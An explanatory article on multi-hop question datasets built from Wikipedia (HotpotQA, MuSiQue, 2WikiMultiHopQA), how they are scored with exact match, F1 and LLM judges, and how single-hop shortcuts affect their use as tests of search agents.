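# Multi-hop questions over Wikipedia as a test of search agents

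## Multi-hop questions, search agents and how answers are scored

A multi-hop question requires facts from two or more pages to answer. For example, to answer "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", a reader has to find the company on the film's page and then the founder on the company's page. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers built several large datasets of such questions from Wikipedia to test how well programs read. Now that language models can use search engines, researchers use the same questions to test search agents. A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer.

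### Hops and question shapes

A hop is one step from a known entity to a new fact or entity, usually on another page. Researchers use the word loosely. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that some count a move between documents as a hop and others count a move between sections of one long document. They leave the unit of text open and define a question as multi-hop, relative to a collection of texts, if establishing its answer takes more than one text from that collection. The number of hops therefore depends on the collection as well as the question. Asking who was US president in the year World War II began takes two hops if one page dates the war and another dates the presidency, but only one if a single page mentions both together.

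Most questions in the Wikipedia datasets are chains, comparisons or a mixture of the two. In a chain, one hop leads to an entity that the question does not name, and the next hop starts from there. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) called this the bridge entity in *HOTPOTQA*. In their example, which asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

A comparison question, such as "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", compares two named entities on some property. Its answer is yes, no or one of the two entities. A bridge-comparison question compares two entities that the reader must first find through two others. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Answering it requires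 four pages, two for the films and two for the directors. The paper's dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, consists of questions generated from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.

In a chain question, the later query depends on the earlier result, since a searcher can't look up a company's founder without knowing which company it is. The two look-ups in a plain comparison are independent, so they can run in either order or at once. A bridge-comparison question requires two chains, followed by a comparison of their results.

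A question can also need more hops than its wording suggests. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, answering "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" means finding his mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and then her father, James Hanks. Mavi and colleagues list another type of question, the intersection, where the answer has to satisfy two conditions. Their example is the only person to win both an Olympic medal and a Nobel prize (Philip Noel-Baker).

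### A search agent at work

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that can search, fetch a page or stop at each step. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent chooses its next action based on the question, its past actions and everything they returned. If the search tool returns whole passages of Wikipedia, the agent can work without fetching pages.

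In a possible run on the La La Land question, the agent reasons that it needs the distributor before it can find a founder, and it searches for "La La Land film distributor". The search tool returns a handful of passages, one of which names Summit Entertainment, the bridge entity, and this completes the first hop. The passages join the agent's history, so it can now search for "Summit Entertainment founder", using a name that was not in the question. The new passages name Bernd Eichinger, a German film producer. The agent decides that it has what it needs, stops and answers "Bernd Eichinger", which is the answer in the dataset.

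A prompt makes the model follow this loop. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents, uses separate text markers for reasoning, queries, search results and the final answer. After writing a query, the model must stop until the software inserts the results. It gets at most four turns per question.

Yu and colleagues name the common ways the run can fail. An agent that answers "Summit Entertainment" has stopped prematurely. An agent that receives a passage naming Eichinger and ignores it shows what they call observation neglect. One that keeps sending the whole question to the search engine with minor changes in wording is issuing ineffective queries. Each of these failures produces a wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. A right answer doesn't show whether the agent searched for each fact, because a model that learned in training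 who distributed the film can skip the first search, and a model that learned who the founder was can skip both.

The reference answer also has a problem. Eichinger founded Summit in 1990 with Arnon Milchan and Andrew Vajna. Lionsgate, which has owned Summit since 2012, is now credited as the film's distributor, and Summit is listed among the production companies. An agent that reads the current pages carefully could name one of Eichinger's partners, or the founder of Lionsgate, and be marked wrong.

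### Four ways to put the same question

Researchers can put one question to a model under quite different conditions, and the resulting scores measure different skills.

| Condition | What the model gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Memory of facts from training |
| Ten supplied paragraphs | The question and ten paragraphs, including the ones that hold the answer | Reading: picking out the relevant paragraphs and connecting them |
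| Fixed corpus | A search tool over a frozen collection, such as a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Writing queries and deciding when to stop, as well as reading |
| Live web | A search engine over the current web | The same skills, plus choosing among sources of uneven quality and coping with pages that have changed |

Yang and colleagues created the ten-paragraph condition by taking the two paragraphs behind each question, adding eight distractors that a word-matching search had returned for the question, and shuffling all ten. 2WikiMultiHopQA is built the same way, except that a bridge-comparison question comes with four relevant paragraphs and six distractors. The model has to ignore the distractors but doesn't have to search. Today's fixed-corpus tests descend from a harder version, also set by Yang and colleagues, in which a system had to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all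 Wikipedia articles.

Memory can help in every row of the table, so a search score is hard to interpret on its own. *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026), a paper on making agents faster, reports results on the same 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with passages from Wikipedia, with live web search, and with no documents. In the last case, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the search tool and answered each sub-question from memory. On F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs here from 0 to 100, the scores were 76.9 with Wikipedia, 73.8 with the web and 42.1 with no documents. On MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, they were 36.5, 25.1 and 15.4 respectively.

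So the system kept more than half of its 2WikiMultiHopQA score with every document removed. Some of that is probably luck, since comparison questions can be guessed. The no-document run was also not quite a closed-book test, because the main model still broke the question into steps. Saberi and colleagues had set the number of steps to two more than the number of pages the dataset lists as needed for each question, which an agent in ordinary use would not know.

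The lower scores on the web may reflect a weak search tool as much as the web itself, because the tool returned five results per query and skipped any page that took longer than three seconds to load. Live search was also slower, taking 21 seconds per 2WikiMultiHopQA question compared with 4 seconds for the local copy of Wikipedia.

### Exact match, F1 and the LLM judge

The multi-hop datasets use two automatic measures from *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading questions by Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and scoring programs normally also ignore capitalization.

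Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer after this clean-up:

EM = identical answers / all questions

F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as a bag of words, without regard to order, and combines precision P with recall R:

P = shared words / words in the given answer

R = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 of a model is the average over all questions. Papers usually multiply both measures by 100.

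An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the given answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same. The score is again a share:

Judge score = answers labeled correct / all questions

Suppose the agent answers "German producer Bernd Eichinger" where the reference is "Bernd Eichinger". The strings differ, so EM is 0. The agent's answer has four words and the reference has two, both of which appear in the answer. Precision is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. A competent judge would label the answer correct and give it a score of 1.

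People also lose points under EM. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of others, the result was 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

F1 reduces that problem but can give a wrong answer a high score, which matters particularly for multi-hop questions. One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The reference answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". An agent that stops one hop early will answer with the father, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". Five of the six words match, so this wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.83, higher than the correct answer got in the Eichinger example.

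Xanh Ho, first author of the 2WikiMultiHopQA paper, later examined these measures with another team in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Eight open-weight models answered questions from four reading datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the relevant text supplied. Two of the researchers then marked 1,288 answers as right or wrong. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with F1 and 0.85 with the best judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B.

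The figure for EM is probably too harsh. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the hand-marked sample matched the reference exactly, but the model scored 61.0 and 34.2 EM on the larger question sets from two of the four datasets. The sample must have heavily overrepresented questions that the model had already failed under EM.

The scores on the larger sets are stronger evidence against EM than the correlations are. On 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, none of them yes-no, Mixtral 8x7B scored 6.9 EM and Gemma 2 9B scored 52.7. When the Qwen judge decided every case that EM had rejected, they scored 66.4 and 68.6. Almost all of the EM gap came from how the two models phrased their answers. EM is likely to cause the same distortion when an agent trained to give bare names is compared with a general chatbot that answers in sentences.

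Judges make mistakes of their own. Agreement with the human markers was strong for numbers (0.90) and names (0.86) but only 0.35 for job titles, where answers often list more or fewer jobs than the reference. One model, asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, listed five, including the reference answer, "actor". The human marker marked that wrong, but the judge marked it right. An answer naming all three founders of Summit would raise the same difficulty. EM would score it 0 and F1 would score it 0.44. A judge could mark it right or wrong, although it is more accurate than the reference.

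### Deep search, and why old reading tests serve for it

Deep search means finding one short, checkable answer through many dependent searches, whereas deep research produces a long report. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) distinguishes quick, concise answers from comprehensive reports. A program can instantly check the name, date or place that a deep search returns, but a reader has to assess a report's coverage and its handling of conflicting sources.

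Researchers reuse reading datasets mainly because their short answers are easy to score. This makes it possible to train agents by trial and error, which requires scoring every attempt. The datasets also record which pages support each answer, so a researcher can check whether the agent retrieved the right ones, such as the page on Summit Entertainment. This helps to distinguish a successful search from a lucky or remembered answer. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA about 193,000, and writing that many new ones by hand would be very expensive.

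Xi and colleagues built their deep search test from seven existing question sets, four of them multi-hop: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and the much smaller Bamboogle. The test uses only 400 of the available questions, and the published averages fit a split of 100 from MuSiQue and 50 from each of the others. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, OpenAI's o3 scored 64 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 50. With 50 questions, that lead is seven answers and could easily be chance. Training made a much larger difference, raising the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 6 to 44.

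In *DeepDive* (2025), a paper on training search agents, agents are expected to reason over hundreds of online sources to locate information that is hard to find. The La La Land question requires only two pages, both on Wikipedia, and names the film to start from.

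## HotpotQA and MuSiQue: questions that needed only one hop, and a dataset built to prevent it

HotpotQA (2018) is the oldest of the Wikipedia datasets now commonly used to test search agents. Every question was meant to require two pages, but within two years other researchers had shown that a reader could answer many of them from one. Some of those researchers then released MuSiQue, which they designed to make skipping a step much harder. Researchers found most of the shortcuts in tests that supplied ten paragraphs with each question. A search agent has to find its own pages, which blocks some of the shortcuts but not others.

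### How crowd workers wrote HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article in an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They treated these links as a graph, with an edge from article A to article B wherever A's first paragraph links to B. A link usually reflects a real relation, such as that between an album and its band, so two linked paragraphs suit a two-hop question. Article B usually serves as the bridge entity.

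A lot of Wikipedia links are useless for writing multi-hop questions. Many articles link to a country's page without having much else in common, and crowd workers struggle to write sensible questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The team therefore limited the bridge entities to hand-picked pages. They went through 591 categories of popular articles, tried sample pairs from each, and kept the categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question.

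Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw two paragraphs at a time. They wrote a question that required both, gave the answer and marked the sentences that determined it, called supporting facts. One pair came from the pages on the rock band Mother Love Bone and on *Return to Olympus*, an album by the band Malfunkshun. The worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of *Apple*, and marked five sentences as supporting facts. According to the first page, that member was the singer Andrew Wood, and the second page links him to Malfunkshun. For comparison questions, the team compiled 42 lists of similar entities, such as the highest mountains, and drew two entities at random from one list.

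This produced 112,779 questions, but some workers had written single-hop ones. The team sampled questions from the most prolific workers. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed just one paragraph, the team put all of that worker's questions into an "easy" training set, which totaled 18,089. A model trained on the rest answered 56,814 questions correctly and with high confidence, and the team added these to the training data too. It divided the remaining hard questions among a final training set, a development set of 7,405 and two test sets of the same size. The test answers are hidden, so most later studies use the development set.

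The sorting removed questions that a 2018 model answered easily, but a question that is hard for such a model may still need only one page. Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 questions from the development and test sets could be answered from one paragraph.

### Why HotpotQA has yes-no questions

Some comparison questions can also be answered from a single page. For example, a worker who sees the pages on Iron Maiden, a British band, and AC/DC, an Australian one, might write "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" A reader can answer that by opening only the Iron Maiden page. Yang and colleagues therefore had workers write some yes-no questions as well, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" Answering that question requires information from both pages.

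The argument works for "the same country" but not for every yes-no question. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used rules to sort HotpotQA's comparison questions. One of their examples is "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" If the first page a reader opens is not about a magazine, the answer is no and the second page is unnecessary. By their count, one page may be enough for 36% of comparison questions and is always enough for another 17%, including either-or questions like the Iron Maiden one. Only 45% always need both pages, usually because they compare numbers or dates, such as who was born first.

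Yes-no questions are also easy to guess. Only about 6% of 100 sampled HotpotQA answers were yes or no, so guessing at random on them adds roughly 3 points to the overall score. Guessing on either-or questions adds more, since comparison questions of all kinds made up 27% of a similar sample and most of them offer two options.

### Answering with a page missing

Min and colleagues trained a model to answer the questions without combining information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, to read the question with one of the ten supplied paragraphs at a time. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model reached 67 F1, while the best systems of the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored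 about 70.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. On the intended route, the paragraph on the reserve names the bonobo, and the paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. The other eight paragraphs supplied with the question cover nature reserves, islands and a French commune. Only the bonobo paragraph describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

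The model still scored 52 F1, down from 67, when the researchers kept only five words of each question, starting with the question word.

People can also answer many HotpotQA questions without both pages. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions, in which one page leads to the other. Those who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87 F1, and those who didn't get the paragraph leading to the answer page still scored 82. F1 isn't exactly the percentage of questions answered correctly, but five points is a small loss for a page the question supposedly requires. Some students may also have already known some of the answers.

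Min and colleagues then went through 100 bridge questions by hand to find out why one page was so often enough.

| What a reader needs, given the ten paragraphs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. Several universities appear in the paragraphs. |
| One page, because no other paragraph fits | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one paragraph describes an actress with a government post. |
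| One page, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder. |
| One page, because the question has only one step | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison. |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. So 69% of these bridge questions needed only one page, compared with the 6% that Yang's team had estimated for all questions. Much of the difference arose because Yang's team looked at the kind of reasoning a question called for, while Min's team also considered whether the other paragraphs offered a competing answer.

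In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found a similar problem in 26 of 50 bridge questions. Their main example asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. A reader is meant to find the father, Peter Schmeichel, first, but only one of the ten paragraphs mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, and it contains the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper".

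They tested whether models were relying on such matches by adding misleading paragraphs. A program copied the paragraph containing the answer, swapped the answer for something similar and replaced the page's title with an unrelated one. The copy might say, for example, that the IFFHS voted someone else World's Best Defender in 1992. The correct answer stays the same because that person isn't Schmeichel's father. A check of 50 altered questions found no contradictions. A reader who follows both steps should be unaffected, but the standard HotpotQA model's exact match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96% of the new failures, the model's answer included text from a false paragraph.

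After training on altered examples, the same model recovered to 37.7. An experiment by Min and colleagues makes it doubtful that the model had learned to take both steps. They replaced the original distractors with paragraphs chosen to fool their one-paragraph model, which lowered its score from 67 to 47 F1. Retraining on distractors of this kind raised the score to 60. Since that model cannot combine paragraphs, it can only have learned different shortcuts.

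### A probe for disconnected reasoning

The success of a model that reads one paragraph at a time shows that shortcuts exist, but an ordinary model that sees all ten paragraphs might not use them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced a way to estimate how much a given model relies on these shortcuts. They call the behavior disconnected reasoning, meaning that the model picks out each fact separately without using one to select another.

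Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. The supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A reader is supposed to take the year from the first fact and look for a country that matches it. But only one fact mentions a country becoming independent, so a reader can answer "India" without checking the year.

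The probe runs the model on the same question twice, first without the fact about the Cold War and then without the fact about India. Both runs include all the irrelevant facts. The probe keeps the answer the model gives with more confidence. If that is "India", the model has reached the right answer without having both facts in the same run. With three or more supporting facts, the probe tries every way of splitting them into two groups (three ways for three facts, seven for four) and counts a success if any split produces the right answer.

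A model gets credit for disconnected reasoning only on questions that it also answers correctly in the normal test. For each question the researchers take the lower of the two scores:

disconnected score = average of min(normal score, probe score)

score from combining facts = normal score − disconnected score

XLNet, then a recent language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. The probe attributed 54.4 of those points to disconnected reasoning, leaving 17.5 for combining facts. The much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper scored about 12 points lower overall but got roughly the same amount from combining facts, so almost all of XLNet's apparent improvement came from better use of shortcuts.

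The 17.5 figure probably underestimates XLNet's ability to combine facts. When the probe removes the fact about the Cold War but still requires an answer, India is the sensible guess, even for a reader who would have checked the year if it were available. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model also loses credit for combining facts if it remembers when the Cold War began. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure because both were tested with the same probe.

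The researchers responded by also testing whether a model could tell if the paragraphs contained enough information to answer the question. They gave it one version of each question with all the supporting facts and other versions with one of them missing. The model could score on a question only if it correctly labeled every version as sufficient or insufficient. A model that doesn't connect the facts fails this test, because the paragraphs still mention a country with an independence date after the Cold War fact is removed, so it labels them sufficient. When the researchers trained XLNet specifically to exploit disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 F1 on the original task and 40.7 on the version with the sufficiency test.

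These models are now obsolete, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the shortcuts are in the questions and paragraphs, so newer models could use them too. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that paragraphs setting up a plausible but wrong chain of reasoning affected a range of large language models, including GPT-4. A missing-paragraph test would be harder to interpret for such models, because they may remember the missing fact.

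### How MuSiQue makes each step depend on the last

Trivedi and the same three co-authors went on to build *MuSiQue* (2021). HotpotQA's workers had started with two paragraphs and had to invent a question that needed both. MuSiQue starts with single-hop questions from existing datasets, including SQuAD, and joins them. Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. For example:

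1. Who was the first President of Namibia? (Sam Nujoma)
2. Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? (Hifikepunye Pohamba)

Replacing the name in the second question with a description from the first gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Joined questions can still allow shortcuts, since the Schmeichel question would fit this pattern. The researchers therefore filtered the pairs with trained models. They masked the linking name in the second question, so that it became "Who succeeded [blank]?", and gave a model the right paragraph mixed with distractors. They discarded the pair if the model could still find the answer, because the second step then didn't depend on the first. This filter should catch the Schmeichel question, because "What was [blank] voted by the IFFHS in 1992?" remains easy to answer. They also discarded first questions that a model could answer without any paragraph, since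 a reader could skip that step by answering from memory.

The surviving pairs can be linked into longer questions with three or four hops. Some are straight chains. To find the currency used where Billy Giles died, a reader goes from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. Others have branches that meet. One question asks when the first restaurant of the company behind the word "McDonaldization" opened in the country where Horndean is located. The reader has to identify McDonald's and England separately before looking up the date, 1974. The dataset has six question shapes, one with two hops, two with three and three with four. Crowd workers rewrote each set of linked questions as a single readable one.

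| Split | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

When multi-hop questions are composed from single-hop ones, the same single-hop question can appear in many of them, so a model could learn its answer in training and reuse it in the test. The researchers split the data to keep sub-questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test sets. They also made the reading test harder by supplying 20 paragraphs per question instead of ten. Many of the distractor paragraphs support other, related questions, so if a question asks about an animal, the paragraphs are less likely to mention only one.

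Finally, they gave each question an unanswerable twin, which has the same wording but comes with paragraphs that lack the answer to one of the sub-questions. For the Namibia question, the paragraphs might describe Pohamba succeeding Nujoma without identifying Nujoma as the first president. As in the team's earlier test, the model has to detect that the information is insufficient, and it gets credit only if it handles both the original question and its twin correctly. Search tests usually use the version of the dataset without twins, since removing a paragraph would have little effect there unless the agent's whole corpus lacked it.

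The design reduced shortcuts but did not eliminate them. A model that reads one paragraph at a time scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, and a model trained to exploit disconnected reasoning scored 68.8 and 37.8. Removing either the masked-question filter or the strict separation of training and test data made the shortcuts more effective. Still, 32 F1 is high for a model that cannot connect two paragraphs. The filters could only remove shortcuts that models of the time could find.

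MuSiQue has no comparison questions, so an agent can't score by choosing between two named options. Its stricter logic makes some questions very unnatural, since few people would look up the opening of a restaurant by way of Horndean. A single-hop question can also become ambiguous when separated from the paragraph it was based on. One four-hop question asks who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state that the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano* came from. The reference answer is Mario Andretti, but many drivers have won the race in Phoenix.

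### Which shortcuts survive when an agent has to search

Min and colleagues suggested two remedies: better distractors, and tests in which the system must retrieve its evidence from a large collection. Search agents in effect face the second kind of test. The bonobo question shows why this should help. The question doesn't contain the word "bonobo", so searching for its words finds pages about nature reserves, as it did when Yang's team collected the distractors. Without a supplied set of paragraphs in which only one animal appears, the agent has to learn from the reserve's page which animal to look for.

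The early results partly support this. When Min and colleagues ran their one-paragraph model on paragraphs from a keyword search over Wikipedia, its score dropped from 67 to 38 F1. The best multi-hop system led it by about 11 points in this setting, compared with 3 when the paragraphs were supplied.

The score could have dropped because the extra paragraphs offered more competing answers, or because the search never found the right page. To separate the two causes, the researchers added the two needed paragraphs to the 500 the search had retrieved, and the model's score rose from 39 to 53 F1. With the answer page present, the model could still get most of its original score through the shortcut, despite hundreds of competing paragraphs. The difficulty of finding that page therefore does much to prevent the shortcut from working in a search test.

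The difficulty of searching all of Wikipedia depends heavily on the type of question. In the first results from Yang and colleagues, moving from ten supplied paragraphs to all of Wikipedia cut the F1 score on bridge questions from 59 to 30. The score on comparison questions fell only from 55 to 51, because both names are usually in the question and a single query can find both pages.

The shortcut most likely to disappear from bridge questions when an agent searches all of Wikipedia is the one that relies on weak distractors. Wikipedia covers many actresses who held government posts, so an agent can't identify the right one without finding out who played Corliss Archer. Questions with weak distractors made up 35% of those that Min's team sorted. Another 26% had redundant wording and 8% had only one step, and these need only one page however large the collection is. For example, an agent that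 searches for the founder of Kaiser Ventures finishes after one hop.

The Schmeichel shortcut may get even easier to use with a search engine, because it depends on distinctive words near the answer, which search engines are built to match. An agent that enters "IFFHS 1992 vote World's Best" has a good chance of finding the father's page without first identifying the father. For this reason, Jiang and Bansal advised dataset builders to keep the last sub-question vague, since a phrase like "What government position" gives a reader much less to match.

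Overlap of this kind is common in HotpotQA. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) compared the wording of the development questions with their supporting pages. Only about 19% followed a pure bridge pattern, in which the question leads to one page and that page leads to the other. Another 15% followed a comparison pattern. In 63%, the question shared enough terms with the supporting pages to allow a mixture of routes. Shared terms often let an agent reach the second page without the first, though they don't guarantee that a search will succeed. The keyword search used by Yang and colleagues put only 56% of the needed paragraphs in its top ten, and a better search engine would find the second page directly more often.

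In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) used four methods to train a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to search. They recorded how often each resulting agent searched, how often it retrieved every page the dataset lists as necessary, and its exact match score.

| Training method | HotpotQA: searches | All pages found | EM | MuSiQue: searches | All pages found | EM |
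|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | 0.00 | 0.0% | 12.9 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 2.1 |
| Search-R1-v0.3 | 0.53 | 6.7% | 19.0 | 0.59 | 1.3% | 3.6 |
| StepSearch | 1.12 | 13.8% | 11.9 | 1.11 | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| DAVID-GRPO | 3.05 | 31.6% | 24.8 | 3.48 | 8.2% | 7.1 |

The agent trained with Search-R1-v0.3 answered 19.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but had all the necessary pages for only 6.7%. It therefore answered at least 12.3% of the questions correctly without the full evidence, which is about two-thirds of its correct answers. Single-hop shortcuts can't explain all of these, since the agent that never searched got 12.9% of the questions right from memory and guessing. Shortcuts and memory contribute little on MuSiQue, where the same lower bound is 2.3% of questions.

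With far more training, the same small model settled on about one search per question under Tree-GRPO and reached 29.5 EM on HotpotQA but 6.6 on MuSiQue. One search is often enough for a comparison question or a redundant bridge question, while a MuSiQue question normally needs at least two. Some of the gap must also come from MuSiQue's longer chains and less familiar facts. These agents are very weak by current standards, and most searched so little because their training had failed, not because they had found a shortcut. Their results are still a warning that a HotpotQA score can rise without much searching.

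An agent can also miss a page that is closely linked to one it has already found. *DetouR* (2026) examined the necessary HotpotQA pages that four agents never retrieved. Between 53% and 73% of them, depending on the agent, were one link away from a page in the top three results of an earlier search. This is expected given how HotpotQA's page pairs were chosen. An agent that can follow links has an easy route to the second page that a search-only agent lacks, but this advantage may not carry over to questions from other sources.

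MuSiQue's design suits searching well, since the last query always depends on an earlier result. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that a system tested on 6,401 individual hops from the development set failed to retrieve the supporting passage for 30.7% of them. For another 27.3%, it had the passage, but an LLM judge decided that the passage lacked the required fact. The second figure is odd because the dataset lists these passages as the evidence. The judge may have been too strict, or some of the passages may leave part of the fact unstated.

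Finding every page doesn't guarantee an answer either. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes two agents that both retrieved all four supporting paragraphs for the question about *Mingus Plays Piano*. One kept a running list of open sub-questions and established facts, from Charles Mingus to Arizona to Phoenix, and answered "Mario Andretti" after 11 turns. The other lost track and ran out of turns at 20. A wrong answer to a four-hop question may therefore reflect a failure to keep track of these facts as much as a failure to find them.

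Researchers sometimes make the search easier. The agent in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) reads the number of hops from each MuSiQue question's identifier and plans that many steps, although an ordinary user would not supply that number. The size of the collection matters even more. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) samples 500 questions from each dataset and searches only the paragraphs that came with them. That is at most 5,000 paragraphs for HotpotQA and 10,000 for MuSiQue, compared with more than five million in HotpotQA's full-Wikipedia version. This smaller pool always contains the right pages and has far fewer competing pages about other actresses or animals, so an agent can again use some shortcuts that would fail in a search of all Wikipedia.

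## 2WikiMultiHopQA: questions generated from Wikidata

2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) came out between HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Ho and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer from one page, along with a complete record of the reasoning behind each answer. They used a program to generate the questions from Wikidata instead of paying people to write them. The program could check every question against its Wikipedia pages, but only by matching strings, which caused many of the dataset's known errors.

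### Building a question from two triples

Wikidata stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Two triples form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the other:

- (Rough Going, director, Wally Van)
- (Wally Van, place of birth, New Hyde Park, New York)

To generate a question, the program picks an entity of a given type, such as a film, and looks up its triples. It keeps those whose relation is on a list drawn up by the researchers. It then moves to the object of each one and repeats the process. One such chain leads from *Rough Going*, a silent western from 1925, to its director, Wally Van (the bridge entity), and then to his place of birth. A template for the two relations turns this chain into the question "Where was the director of film Rough Going born?"

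Each entity also has a Wikipedia article, but the researchers used only its opening summary. The program accepts a chain question if the two summaries pass four checks.

| Check | In the *Rough Going* question |
|---|---|
| The first page mentions the bridge entity | The film's page names Wally Van as director |
| The second page mentions the answer | Van's page gives New Hyde Park, New York, as his birthplace |
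| The first page doesn't mention the answer | New Hyde Park doesn't appear on the film's page |
| The second page doesn't mention the starting entity | The film's title doesn't appear on Van's page |

The third check stops a reader from finding the answer on the film's page. The fourth makes it harder to reach Van's page without reading the film's page first, because the title in the question doesn't match anything on Van's page. The fourth check probably also makes obscure works more common in the dataset, since the summary of a famous director's article tends to name the director's famous films. This is useful in a search test because models are less likely to remember obscure facts.

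These checks apply only to the summaries. A director's full article usually lists their films, so an agent that searches full articles may find the director's page just by searching for a film's title.

The checks also don't cover the other paragraphs supplied in the reading version of the test. For those, Ho and colleagues retrieved the 50 paragraphs closest in wording to the question, then chose distractors that described the same types of entity as the relevant pages. HotpotQA had no such filter, so a question about an animal could come with only one paragraph about an animal. The filter doesn't always work. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), which uses the *Rough Going* question as a test case, briefly describes its distractors. They include a museum director, an actress and a socialite who share the surname Going, and two directors of film and television. Based on those descriptions, Van is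 the only film director with a stated birthplace, so a reader could guess New Hyde Park without looking at the film's page.

For comparison questions, the program picks two entities of the same type at random, finds a relation they share and checks that each value appears on the right page. To make the templates, the researchers took 17,456 comparison questions from HotpotQA, replaced the names with labels, wrote templates from the resulting patterns, and dropped any that would produce single-hop questions. They extended these templates to make the bridge-comparison questions, some of which are barely grammatical ("Which film has the director died later").

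### Four types of question

| Type | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | 45% | Where the director of *Rough Going* was born |
| Comparison | 57,989 | 30% | Whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | 21% | Whether the director of *Fugitives for a Night* or of *Chinese in Paris* died later |
| Inference | 7,478 | 4% | Who Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt's mother-in-law was |
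| Total | 192,606 | 100% | |

Compositional and inference questions both chain two triples, but an inference question replaces the two relations with a single one. For example, one question asks for the mother-in-law of Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt. Her husband was Cornelius Vanderbilt II, and his mother was Maria Louisa Kissam. The question doesn't mention a husband, so the reader has to know that a mother-in-law is a spouse's mother. A compositional question has to state both relations because no single word covers them, as with the birthplace of a film's director.

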